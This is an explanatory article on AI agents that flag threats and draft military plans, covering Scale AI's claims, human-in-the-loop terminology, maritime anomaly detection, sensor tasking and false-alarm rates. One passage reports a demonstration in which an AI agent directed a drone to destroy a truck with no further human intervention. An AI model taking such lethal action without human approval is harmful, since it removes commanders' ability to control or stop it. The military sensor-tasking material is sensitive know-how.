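# Agentic alerting and agentic planning: AI agents that detect threats and draft military plans

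## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Agentic alerting and agentic planning are two military uses of AI agents. An agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, with tools and memory, without a prompt for each step. In agentic alerting, agents monitor many sensor and intelligence feeds, detect anomalies, task other sensors to gather more evidence, and send ranked alerts to people. In agentic planning, agents draft courses of action, run them through simulations, and present ranked options to planners. A course of action is a proposed way for a force to carry out a mission, specific enough for a commander to compare it with others.

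Scale AI popularised the two terms and sells both kinds of system. Its white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), published that January, devotes a case study to each and reports that the company is building both for the US Department of War, the current name of the Department of Defense. Scale, which Alexandr Wang founded in 2016, prepares training data for AI developers and builds applications for companies and governments. Scale ends the paper by asking the Pentagon and Congress to turn such prototypes into programmes of record, which have their own lasting line in the defence budget. The company stands to gain if they agree, and it already does substantial business with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) describes a May 2026 contract for sifting data and assisting decisions that was five times the size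 of a deal from the previous September. Scale's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the paper's performance claims, though not to reject its definitions.

The phrase "agentic alerting" is a little older than the paper. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, used it for software that would let people manage decisions instead of watching screens. Tadross and Strohmeyer were Scale executives, and the article discloses their commercial interest. Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale's white paper acknowledges the lab as a research partner.

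### The decision cycle

Scale places the two functions on the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, a model of decision-making that the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed. A force collects information, works out what it means, decides on a response and carries it out. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Opponents run their cycles at the same time, so the faster side keeps changing a situation that the slower side is still trying to understand. Scale compares this to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one the other makes.

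In this scheme, alerting belongs to the observe and orient stages, where there is too much data. Planning belongs to the decide stage, where staff work is slow. Scale says a theatre-level plan can take up to two years. Neither function covers the act stage. The fit is somewhat loose, though, because alerting contains a small cycle of its own. An alerting agent that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious boat has chosen an action and carried it out.

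The paper illustrates alerting with a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) in a crowded strait at night. Tankers' transponders are not reporting their current positions, fishing boats are deliberately running dark, and hostile drones are flying just above the waves. Submarines may be nearby, and intercepted communications suggest a possible missile launch inland. In the worst case, every sensor triggers and the real threat goes unnoticed among the other alerts. Scale proposes adding a layer of agents on top of the force's existing sensors and alerting tools. The agents combine the feeds, rank and explain what they find, and shift sensors towards the contacts that matter most.

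The scene stops at the alert, but an earlier passage of the paper describes what would follow. That passage discusses the Dowding System, the British air defence network of 1940, in which women in an underground "filter room" combined radar reports into a single picture of incoming raids. Scale imagines an agentic version in which one agent detects the first indicator of an attack and others check it against further feeds. The system then alerts key people and redirects sensors, while queuing planning and simulation tools to develop countermeasures for a commander's approval. In the strait, the watch officer would receive a top-ranked alert about the drones. A handful of simulated responses, such as moving an escort or changing course, would arrive soon afterwards, and the commander would pick one or none of them.

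### What makes software an agent

Scale lists five layers in an agent. The data layer supplies live and historical machine-readable information. The reasoning layer, which usually relies on a large language model, repeatedly interprets the situation, takes a step, observes the result and updates. Tools let the model take actions such as querying a database, running code, starting a simulation or steering a sensor. Memory and orchestration track the objective over many steps, divide the work among specialised agents and determine when to refer a matter to a person. The fifth layer, test and evaluation, is really a discipline that developers apply to the other four.

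An agent differs from older software in how it could handle, for example, a dark fishing boat. A chatbot does nothing until an officer pastes in a report about the boat and asks a question, and it stops once it has answered. An image classifier labels a camera frame, perhaps as "fishing vessel" with a confidence score, and would give the same frame the same label whatever else was happening that night. A rule-based fusion engine merges the boat's radar and infrared detections into one track, then raises an alarm if the track meets a prewritten rule, such as no transponder and a speed above twenty knots. An agent could start from that alarm, retrieve the boat's earlier movements, compare them with intelligence reports, task a drone's camera, wait for the picture, and then raise the alert or drop it. Nobody has to script that order of steps in advance, but the drawback is that nobody has checked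 it in advance.

Scale says its agents differ from fusion engines in having "judgement", which it attributes to the guidance that people build into them. The engineering behind this, as the paper describes it, consists of prompts, memory routines, fine-tuned models, and rules about how an agent may call a tool. The paper also claims that existing fusion engines cannot produce quantitative measures of risk for a commander. That seems too broad, since trackers that attach a probability to each contact are decades older than language models. The better-founded contrast is that a language model can often use information its designers did not foresee, such as a paragraph in an intelligence report, while a fusion engine can use only the kinds of information its designers provided for.

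Other definitions vary. An article from the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, distinguishes agentic AI by its independence from individual prompts. Friar and Payne (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a report for a Defense Department information centre, go further and describe agents that make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) uses a much looser definition, under which running a scheduled search is enough to qualify. By that definition, a lot of ordinary automation is already agentic, which benefits anyone selling it. A contributor to Small Wars Journal worries about this and asks for clear definitions and demonstrated performance so that buyers can tell agentic AI from "imitators".

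The abilities of the reasoning layer are also in dispute. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argued in July 2025 that people can give agents tasks that require more computation than language models can perform. His argument uses the time-hierarchy theorem, a proof in computer science that more computing time lets a machine solve problems it otherwise could not. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If a task needs more operations than the model performs across all its tokens, part of the answer has to be a guess.

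This affects alerting and planning to different degrees. An agent that passes a missile's trajectory to a physics simulator moves the hard computation out of the model, and the simulator has no such limit per token. The limit still applies to whatever the model works out itself, such as which of forty contacts to simulate and whether the result makes sense, though it is unclear how often such work comes close to it. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told the same outlet that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He may well be right, but Sikka's point is about correctness rather than speed.

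### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe people's roles in such systems. A person is in the loop when each action needs their approval, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while they supervise and can intervene. People are out of the loop (Scale writes "off the loop") when no one can intervene in time. These phrases come more from academic debate than from regulation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon revised that policy in 2023, noted that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The official categories are semi-autonomous weapons, which an article in Just Security matches roughly to "in the loop", and operator-supervised weapons, which it matches to "on the loop".

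Scale's white paper argues for moving commanders "on the loop" but uses the phrase in two senses. In one passage, commanders are on the loop when the system presents them with higher-level courses of action for decision. By the ordinary definition, a commander who has to choose before anything happens is still in the loop; she has only stopped approving the smaller steps underneath. Elsewhere in the paper, the phrase has its ordinary meaning, with people supervising and setting guardrails while the system acts. The blog post that launched the paper, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), adds to the confusion by describing being in the loop as manually reviewing every data packet, which no commander does. Giving up that task is very different from giving up approval of an action.

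Decision-support software is also distinct from an autonomous weapon system. It gives a person an alert, an assessment or an option, and nothing happens to a target unless someone acts on it. The Pentagon directive that took effect in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so a supervising software agent could not fill the role.

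By this test, both of Scale's functions are decision support, and so is the nearest official equivalent, the Department of War's Agent Network. A June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It names Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra, as the contractors. The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It uses neither of Scale's terms, although the project performs part of both functions.

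Agents can also control weapons. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated it to smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone then found and blew up an unarmed truck with no further human intervention. Scale's paper also describes planning, delegation and sub-agents, but its alerting agents control sensors and its planning agents call simulators, whereas Scout's agents controlled an explosive charge. Whether an agent can control a weapon therefore depends on which tools its designers connect it to, and they can change those later.

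### What is new and what is relabelled

Much of what the two terms cover has older names. Intelligence services have long practised indications and warning, which means watching for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack, and Jensen and colleagues use that phrase for what their agents would do. Their article opens with an invented example of this by an unusual method, in which an agent detects that iron, copper and coal prices are moving as they did before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. Using one sensor's detection to direct another to the same place is usually called "tipping and cueing"; Scale calls it cross-cueing. Decision support already includes the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and mission-control platform, which US forces were using in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration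 With Focus on Maven* (2026). Computerised warning is also decades old. The white paper cites SAGE, the system behind North American air defence from the late 1950s to the early 1980s, which ran on a 250-ton computer with 60,000 vacuum tubes.

Agentic planning also builds on existing practice. In the US military's seven-step Joint Planning Process, staffs already develop courses of action and test them in wargames and simulations. The armed services own hundreds of simulation models, and specialist analysts run them.

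The new part is narrower, though it would be valuable if it worked. A language model can take in a written report and a sensor track together and choose the next check without a rule for that exact case. In planning, a staff officer could request a simulation in plain language, and agents could then read the results, adjust the variables and run it again. Scale AI describes near-term alerting modestly, as a synthesis layer over existing sensors with no new sensor architecture, but it also calls agents a "definitive break from the past". That phrase is accurate only if software can make good choices about steps that people used to choose themselves or write down as rules.

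### How finished the systems are

Scale's white paper is inconsistent about how mature the two functions are. Its executive summary describes agentic AI as "ready to deliver greater decision advantage today", and its recommendations refer to "mature applied technologies ready for immediate use". Elsewhere, the paper calls both functions prototypes that will come online in the near future, and describes planning as the more nascent of the two. It also concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature. The paper says that plans that update themselves from live sensor data as events unfold are "not yet a capability". A planner could still respond to an alert in the strait by starting a simulation by hand.

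Reading "ready" as a reference to agent technology in general, and "prototype" as a reference to the two military systems, would reconcile some of this. The paper's "Horizon-Gate framework" could have settled the question. It sorts AI products into five stages, from proven systems already in use to concepts five to ten years away, but the paper never says where alerting or planning falls. The middle stage, "engineering-gated", covers missions that today's models can support in principle, after serious engineering and testing. In the launch post, Tadross and Jonker explain the same label as "robust, accredited, and mission-ready", which goes well beyond the paper's definition.

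Later statements have not cleared this up. In June 2026, a Scale AI post described the Pentagon as still "testing the capabilities of agents". Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a follow-up for European readers published a month later, refers to agentic systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands" and, some pages on, to systems "under development and testing". Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, a sales page, advertises "mission-ready" agentic products that the military trusts in production, but it lists only a general agent platform, a data service and a testing service.

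A prototype being tested at a headquarters could fit most of these descriptions at once. Thunderforge is such a prototype for planning. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded it to Scale in March 2025, and two US commands were testing it when the white paper appeared. There is less public evidence for alerting. The paper names no contract for it, and the only suggestion that a military headquarters has tried it is a passage on NATO that urges US European Command to share lessons from experiments with both prototypes.

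## How alerting agents detect and check an anomaly

On a conventional watch floor, most sensors have their own console and a fixed rule for what appears on it. For example, radars at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace, pick up far more than anyone could look at. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said in a briefing covered by DefenseScoop that operators therefore set "velocity gates" to hide slow objects. Filters for size and altitude also keep wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts, according to FlightGlobal. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the continent in early 2023, NORAD lowered the speed threshold and soon found other slow objects. Lieutenant-General Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian parliamentarians that the new setting was probably the reason, and that it would also bring more false contacts, such as birds or dust in the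 wind, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

Fusion engines merge detections from individual sensors into tracks, which Scale AI acknowledges they already do at machine speed. The work is slower when a merged track still makes no sense, because an analyst has to look the vessel up in a register, read the latest intelligence, check another system's display, and ask whoever controls a drone or satellite for another look. The displays may be separate because they belong to different systems. The U.S. Coast Guard, for example, describes an effort to connect Minotaur, a system on its aircraft, with Sextant, a system on its cutters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is prototyping the link.

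Agentic alerting is mainly an attempt to automate this slow part. Suppose a small cargo ship in Scale's scenario leaves the shipping lane in the strait, turns towards the carrier group, and stops broadcasting its position. An agentic system would have to detect the change, choose a sensor to check it, assess the result, and alert the right people.

### Learning what is normal

Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Software can use months of these messages to establish what traffic is normal in an area. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of abnormal behaviour that software can look for in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, closely approaching another vessel, and entering a forbidden zone. Software can detect entry into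 a forbidden zone with a map and a simple rule, but it needs some estimate of what ships normally do to detect the other four.

The simplest estimate is a standardised deviation score:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a measurement, such as the ship's speed, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement in past traffic. If cargo ships in the lane average 12 knots with a standard deviation of 2, a ship traveling at 20 knots scores 4, which would trigger an alert in a system with a threshold of 3.

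A single average can be misleading, though. If half the ships in a lane steer due east (090 degrees) and half due west (270 degrees), their average course is due south (180 degrees). A ship that turned south across the traffic would then get an anomaly score of zero, even though no other ship steers that way.

Density methods avoid this by scoring how rare a combination of position, speed and course has been:

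$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of past traffic around that combination. The southbound ship now scores high, because few ships have ever done the same thing in the same place. A related approach uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points with enough close neighbours and leaves the rest as noise. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) cites earlier work that found maritime anomalies this way.

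Reconstruction-error methods train a neural network to compress normal tracks and rebuild them. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the real track and the rebuilt one, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. A network trained only on normal tracks should rebuild an unusual one badly.

Prediction-error methods forecast where a ship or aircraft will be and measure how far off the forecast was:

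$$e_t = \text{distance}(x_t, \hat{x}_t)$$

The most basic forecast assumes constant speed and course, so the predicted position is $\hat{x}_{t+\Delta} = x_t + v_t\Delta$. *WAY* (2025) mentions two other established tools. The extended Kalman filter updates an estimate of position and its uncertainty with each new measurement. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process models movement that drifts back towards an average and can forecast a ship's position hours ahead. The same calculations work for aircraft, but over much shorter intervals.

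These methods detect some kinds of anomaly much better than others. In *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen detectors on the tracks of cargo ships and tankers off western Australia. Public AIS data rarely has labels for suspicious behaviour, so the researchers inserted three kinds of artificial anomaly. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous point above a random normal one; guessing would give 50 per cent. On 12-step tracks, the best result was 94 per cent for route deviations, 75 per cent for near-collisions, and only 55 per cent for jumps in reported position without a matching change in speed or course. The researchers interpret such jumps as sensor faults, but a crudely falsified position could look much the same.

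The 94 per cent also makes the detector look better than it is, because only about 2.4 per cent of the points were anomalous. The detector's precision, averaged over its possible thresholds, was about 29 per cent. At most thresholds, the majority of its alerts would be false.

The benchmark also found that rarity was a poor guide to some anomalies, although density methods assume that rare behaviour is the behaviour worth checking. Selecting the rarest 5 per cent of points found 23 per cent of the route deviations, but only 3 per cent of the position jumps and 4 per cent of the near-collisions. A random 5 per cent would have found slightly more of the last two. A neural network was better at finding near-collisions when it received the difference between two ships' movements instead of a single track. In one setting, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies found,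 rose from 16 to 42 out of 100, although this network also had labelled examples to learn from.

The researchers left out fishing and passenger vessels, partly because these vessels move so irregularly. This is a serious omission in a crowded strait where some fishing boats deliberately stop broadcasting their position.

A baseline can include geography as well as past traffic. To help protect undersea infrastructure, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, mapped feasible routes through the Baltic Sea and trained a classifier to find tracks that did not fit them. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 84 per cent. The anomalies were again artificial, and the dataset was balanced between normal and anomalous tracks, a very different mix from the one a watch officer faces.

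### A worked example off New York

Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, took prediction error all the way from a ship's position to a satellite schedule. They trained a neural network called TrAISformer on about nine weeks of AIS data from the approaches to New York in early 2024. On later data that it had not seen, the forecast error was 1.48 km one hour ahead and 7.16 km six hours ahead. (The paper calls this a mean squared error but gives it in kilometres, so it is probably best read as a typical distance.)

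The trigger was an error of more than 3 km against a forecast made from data up to an hour old, or about twice the typical one-hour error. On 30 March 2024, this rule produced four "tips", the paper's word for alerts that justify another look. Each tip then received a score:

$$s = \alpha\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\phi}\right)+\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\log(1+\Delta)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the forecast error and $\theta$ is the 3 km threshold. $\Delta$ is a lead time in hours, based on how well the model forecasts that type of vessel. A longer lead time lowers the urgency. The weight $\alpha$ balances deviation against urgency. Weissman and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\Delta$ to 3 hours.

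For a ship 6 km from its forecast position, the first term is $0.5\times(1-3/6)=0.25$ and the second is $0.5/(1+\log 4)\approx0.21$, giving a score of 0.46. A ship 12 km away would score 0.58. All four tips had the same lead time, so their scores could differ only because of the size of the error. The formula does not distinguish smuggling from engine trouble.

The value of a picture then falls in proportion to $e^{-0.2t}$, where $t$ is the number of hours since the tip. Three simulated satellites each had one pass of 80 to 87 seconds over the area that afternoon. If the 6 km deviation had occurred at 18:30 UTC (14:30 in New York), a picture at 18:57 UTC would have been worth about 0.42 and one at 20:05 about 0.33. The scheduler ranked the four tips along with 100 invented sites of interest. Of these 104 requests, 85 had a usable satellite pass, and the scheduler fitted in 81 to 83 of them,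 depending on how it ranked them.

The chain works mathematically, but the example shows that it would be hard to use. Each request for a ship covered a square 200 metres wide, while the typical one-hour forecast error was more than seven times that width. The ship could easily be outside the image unless the satellite photographed a much wider area than requested. The forecasts were also least reliable for these four ships, because the system had flagged them after its forecasts for them failed. A ship that kept broadcasting would solve this problem, but the ship in the strait has gone silent. The simulation allowed up to 100 per cent cloud cover, even though its satellites carried optical cameras, which cannot see through cloud. Nobody established what the four ships were doing, so there is no way to tell how many of the tips were correct.

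For one ship, the container vessel HMM Garnet, the researchers matched a request to a real pass by Sentinel-2, a European observation satellite. The demonstration used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, only to describe the picture.

### Choosing where to look next

In the strait, the same kind of trigger would start cross-cueing, which Tadross and Jonker describe as a low-fidelity sensor tasking a high-fidelity one. In an example from Scale's white paper, a ground sensor detects a seismic disturbance and passes the coordinates to an orchestrating agent, which turns a camera or a drone towards the spot. This lets cheap sensors cover a wide area and reserves the expensive ones for places where something has happened.

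Good sensors are scarce, so the system needs a rule for moving them. The standard rule in decision theory is the value of information (VoI), which is the expected improvement in a decision from taking another look, minus the cost of looking:

$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]-c$$

$U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$, $o$ is what the sensor might report, and $c$ is the cost of using the sensor. The first term is the average outcome if the commander sees the report and then picks the best action. The second is the best she can expect if she decides now.

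In an example with invented numbers, the silent cargo ship has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. Sending an escort to meet it means a loss of 20 units whether or not it is hostile. Ignoring it means a loss of 100 units if it is hostile and none if it is harmless, so the average loss is 10. Without more information, the commander should ignore the ship because the average loss is lower.

A drone's camera would flag 90 per cent of hostile ships and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100 ships like this one, it would flag 9 of the 10 hostile ships and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Half of the flagged ships are hostile, so it is worth escorting all 18, at a cost of 360. The one missed hostile ship costs another 100, which brings the total to 460, or 4.6 per ship, compared with 10 without the camera. The camera is therefore worth 5.4 units per ship, or 3.4 if diverting the drone costs 2.

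A second radar is closer but less accurate. It would flag 60 per cent of hostile ships and 30 per cent of harmless ones, or 6 hostile and 27 harmless ships out of 100. Only 18 per cent of the flagged ships are hostile, so the expected loss from ignoring a flagged ship is 18, still less than the loss from using the escort. The commander would therefore ignore the ship whether or not the radar flagged it. Although the radar provides some information about the ship, it has no value for this decision, and the commander should send the drone.

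The drone's value depends just as much on how likely the commander already thinks it is that the ship is hostile. If she put the chance at 2 per cent, she would be right to ignore even a flagged ship, and at 90 per cent she would send the escort whatever the camera showed. The drone is most useful when she is unsure and what it finds could change her decision.

Scale's white paper also uses the name "VoI", but for a different rule. It describes agents that decide which event poses the highest threat and give that event more resolution and a higher frame rate. Prioritizing this way may be right for following a known threat, since a force needs good tracking to defend itself. But if the aim is to check whether something is a threat at all, the rule could waste the best camera on a contact that everyone is already sure about.

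An agent can also use VoI to choose what to send over a narrow link. Suppose the drone's full frame takes 8 megabits and a cropped image of the ship takes 1. The crop reveals 80 per cent of hostile ships instead of 90, with the same false positive rate, so its value is 4.6 instead of the full frame's 5.4. If the link can carry only 8 megabits before the commander has to decide, the agent could send one full frame or crops of eight similar ships, which would have a total value of 36.8. *Event-Inference Reliability for Physical AI over Wireless Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes how informative a sensor reading is from whether the network delivers it. A perfect connection is of little help if hostile and harmless ships produce nearly the same reading.

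Researchers have long automated this kind of choice, particularly for tracking objects in space. *Information-Driven Search and Track of Novel Space Objects* (2024) cites work on information-based sensor management from 2008. Many of these systems maximise mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about a target. *Unified Orbit-Attitude Estimation and Sensor Tasking Framework* (2026) uses it to assign satellites to 202 simulated targets, many of them far beyond ordinary Earth orbits, and recomputes the assignments at set intervals, such as every two hours. Mutual information is easier to calculate than VoI because nobody has to quantify the harm of a missed attack. However, it would assign some value to the second radar for reducing uncertainty that made no difference to the commander.

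### Combining the evidence and raising the alert

The drone reaches the cargo ship and its camera flags it as hostile. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid o)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid o)} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(o\mid \text{hostile})}{P(o\mid \text{harmless})}$$

The odds that the ship was hostile were 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. The camera is nine times as likely to flag a hostile ship as a harmless one, so its flag raises the odds to even, or 50 per cent. If a radar satellite then produced a reading four times as common among hostile ships, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

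That last step assumes the two sensors make mistakes independently. If both mistake the same stack of containers for a launcher, the second reading adds almost nothing, and multiplying the ratios gives false confidence. *Event-Inference Reliability* handles this by modelling the readings jointly, which shows whether they are redundant or complementary. An automated system that gathers many readings quickly has more chances to count the same mistake twice.

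A missing AIS signal is also weak evidence by itself. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) combines AIS with satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud, to find ships that are not broadcasting. It warns that radar detectors can confuse ships with wakes, buoys and platforms, and that a radar detection with no matching AIS signal does not prove illegal fishing. It therefore recommends that people be able to trace each alert back to the sensors available, the result of the AIS match, the vessel's past movements and the uncertainty of the result. For the cargo ship, an officer would want to know whether the transponder stopped sending or the receiver stopped picking up its signal.

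The agent then ranks the anomalies. One reasonable score multiplies the probability of a threat by the harm it could do. The ship, with a probability of 50 per cent and a potential harm of 100 units, scores 50. A possible missile launch inland, with a probability of only 5 per cent but a potential harm of 2,000 units, scores 100 and ranks higher. The score from the New York example could not produce this ranking because it contained no estimate of harm.

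Who receives the alert depends partly on the time available. A drone flying at 150 knots reaches a ship 15 km away in a little over three minutes, so the warning has to go straight to that ship. The possible missile launch should also go to a headquarters that can warn the wider theatre. Rules based on distance, type of threat and area of responsibility can handle most of this routing.

The system must then decide what to do with the drone. Scale describes agents that predict a target's path with physics-based models and move cameras ahead of it, allowing for terrain that blocks the view. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) plans beyond the next look, because a good look now can leave a sensor badly placed later. *VISTA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach its scheduler to assign each sensor to one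 object or to none. With any of these methods, an opponent who understands how sensors are assigned could use decoys to draw the drone away.

### What a language model adds

The ship has now passed through every stage of an alerting system, and most of the calculations involved did not need a language model.

| Step | Older methods | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a baseline | Averages, densities, neural networks trained on tracks | Context from written notices and reports |
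| Score and trigger | Standardised, reconstruction or prediction error | Little for numerical data, on current evidence |
| Cue another sensor | Value of information, mutual information | A check that nobody listed in advance |
| Combine evidence | Kalman filters, Bayes' rule | Facts from text, and the meaning of a scene |
| Rank | Probability multiplied by harm | Priorities taken from a commander's written guidance |
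| Route the alert | Rules on distance, threat and area | An explanation in plain language |
| Retask sensors | Schedulers, reinforcement learning | Sensor orders written from a plain-language request |

A language model can do some of the numerical work too. *AIS-LLM* (2025) uses one in a system that predicts a ship's next 24 positions from 18 past ones. But that task doesn't require language, and the evidence from spacecraft monitoring is discouraging. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested open-source language models on simulated spacecraft data with sensor faults. The models did well with one signal, though worse than the best specialised detectors. With several related signals, the accuracy of their alarms was close to that of random guessing. Asking a model to forecast the next values and measuring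 the error worked better than asking it to point out the anomalies.

Liu and colleagues did not test proprietary models, and newer models may do better. An agent could also avoid much of the problem by calling a specialised detector as a tool, but then the older statistical methods detect the anomaly.

The case for using language models is stronger when detecting an anomaly depends on understanding what an object means. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested vision-language models on hazards such as a nearby fire or a keep-out sign, using pictures from a research vessel in a harbour to which an image generator had added the flames and signs. Such scenes are difficult for conventional navigation software because it has to interpret what the object implies as well as locate it.

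Agents are probably most useful for handling written information. Suppose a notice published that morning says that a cargo ship will leave the lane to deliver equipment to an offshore platform, and that its transponder is faulty. A fusion engine has no field for this notice. An agent could find it, connect it to the silent ship, and lower the alert's priority. But the agent could also connect it to the wrong ship. The watch officer would then have trouble spotting the danger, because the alert would have dropped off the list.

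Scale's claim that "judgement" separates its agents from fusion engines is therefore only partly right. Judgement could mean choosing the next check according to the circumstances, which a VoI scheduler already does with costs and probabilities that people can inspect, or weighing one sensor against another, which Bayes' rule does. NORAD's velocity gates also have "tunable thresholds", which Scale lists among the features that make its system a trusted partner. The agents' real advantage is that they can use unforeseen information like the notice, but an agent still has to convert the notice into a number, such as how much less likely the ship now is to be hostile, before the ranking can use it.

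Those numbers may be unreliable. To build their benchmark, Hwang and colleagues used a small language model to rate how plausible an anomaly would be at different points in a ship's track. They had to rescale its ratings because, they note, language models' scores are poorly calibrated. Three sizes of the same model agreed only moderately about the two single-ship anomalies, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.71. The ratings were good enough for placing test anomalies, but they might not be good enough for deciding which of two ships gets the only drone.

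An earlier US Navy programme, Fast C2AP, let watch-standers compose and launch "intelligent software agents" to monitor shipping, according to Tech Monitor. During a two-week NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, the agents reportedly increased the number of tracks that people could process by two orders of magnitude, but the article gives no figure for how many alerts were correct. Fast C2AP predates today's language models, which suggests that much of the time saved by an alerting agent may come from ordinary automation.

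A fair test of Scale's claim would compare a system that has a fusion engine and a good sensor scheduler with one that also has a language model. Both systems would need the same feeds and the same limit on alerts per hour. Scale's case study on alerting contains no test results, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) found few cases where anyone had explored such agents for managing anomalies. Its maritime example was about maintaining ships' equipment, where a language model suggested possible causes of a fault.

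## Why most alerts about rare threats are false

A high accuracy score does not mean that a detector's alerts are usually right. The ship-tracking benchmark by Hwang and colleagues showed that most of a good detector's alerts can be false even when about one point in forty is anomalous. Real attacks are far rarer, so false alerts about them will outnumber correct ones by much more.

### How the base rate determines precision

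Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

The base rate $b$ is the share of observed objects that are threats. The detection rate $d$ is the share of threats that the detector flags, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless objects that it flags.

Suppose a system sees 10,000 tracks a day and 1 in 100,000 is a threat, so a threat turns up about once every ten days. A radar detector catches 99 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day, it raises 0.099 correct alerts and about 100 false ones:

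$$\frac{0.99\times0.00001}{0.99\times0.00001+0.01\times0.99999}\approx0.001$$

Only about 0.1 per cent of the alerts are for real threats, so an officer would check roughly a thousand alerts for each threat she found.

This is still a good detector. An alert multiplies the odds that a track is a threat by 99, but the odds were so low to begin with that the track is almost certainly harmless. Halving the false positive rate would double the precision, while raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely change it, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless tracks.

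Buyers therefore need to know the false positive rate, which publicity for these systems can leave out. *Defense Department tests AI software, advances to improve physical security posture* (Shinego, 2024) describes the Pentagon's 2024 test of AI software called Scylla on security cameras at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky. ExecutiveGov quotes the project's leader, Chris Willoughby, as reporting a detection rate above 96 per cent and significantly fewer false alarms, but the quotation doesn't include a false alarm rate. If one object in 100,000 were an intruder and the software detected 96 per cent of intruders, about one alert in a thousand would be correct at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with about half at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

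Scale AI's claim that agentic alerting "restores the signal-to-noise ratio" is essentially a claim about precision. Nobody can check it without knowing the false positive rate and how rare the threats were.

### When a second sensor helps

Cross-cueing can greatly raise precision. Suppose the radar directs a camera to every track it flags, and the system raises an alert only if the camera confirms the threat. The camera confirms 95 per cent of threats and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of harmless tracks. If its errors are independent of the radar's, the system raises about 2 false alerts a day instead of 100, and precision rises to about 4.5 per cent. Adding a third sensor that is as accurate as the camera, with errors independent of the other two, would cut false alerts to one every 25 days and raise precision to about 69 per cent.

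Independence here means that the camera is no more likely to misclassify a harmless track when the radar has misclassified it. Suppose the camera repeats half of the radar's 100 daily mistakes, perhaps because both misclassify a certain kind of fishing boat as an attack craft. It would then wrongly confirm those 50 tracks and 2 per cent of the other 50, leaving 51 false alerts a day. Precision would be about 0.2 per cent, hardly better than with the radar alone.

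| Share of the radar's mistakes that the camera repeats | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 12 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 51 | 0.2% |
| All | 100 | 0.1% |

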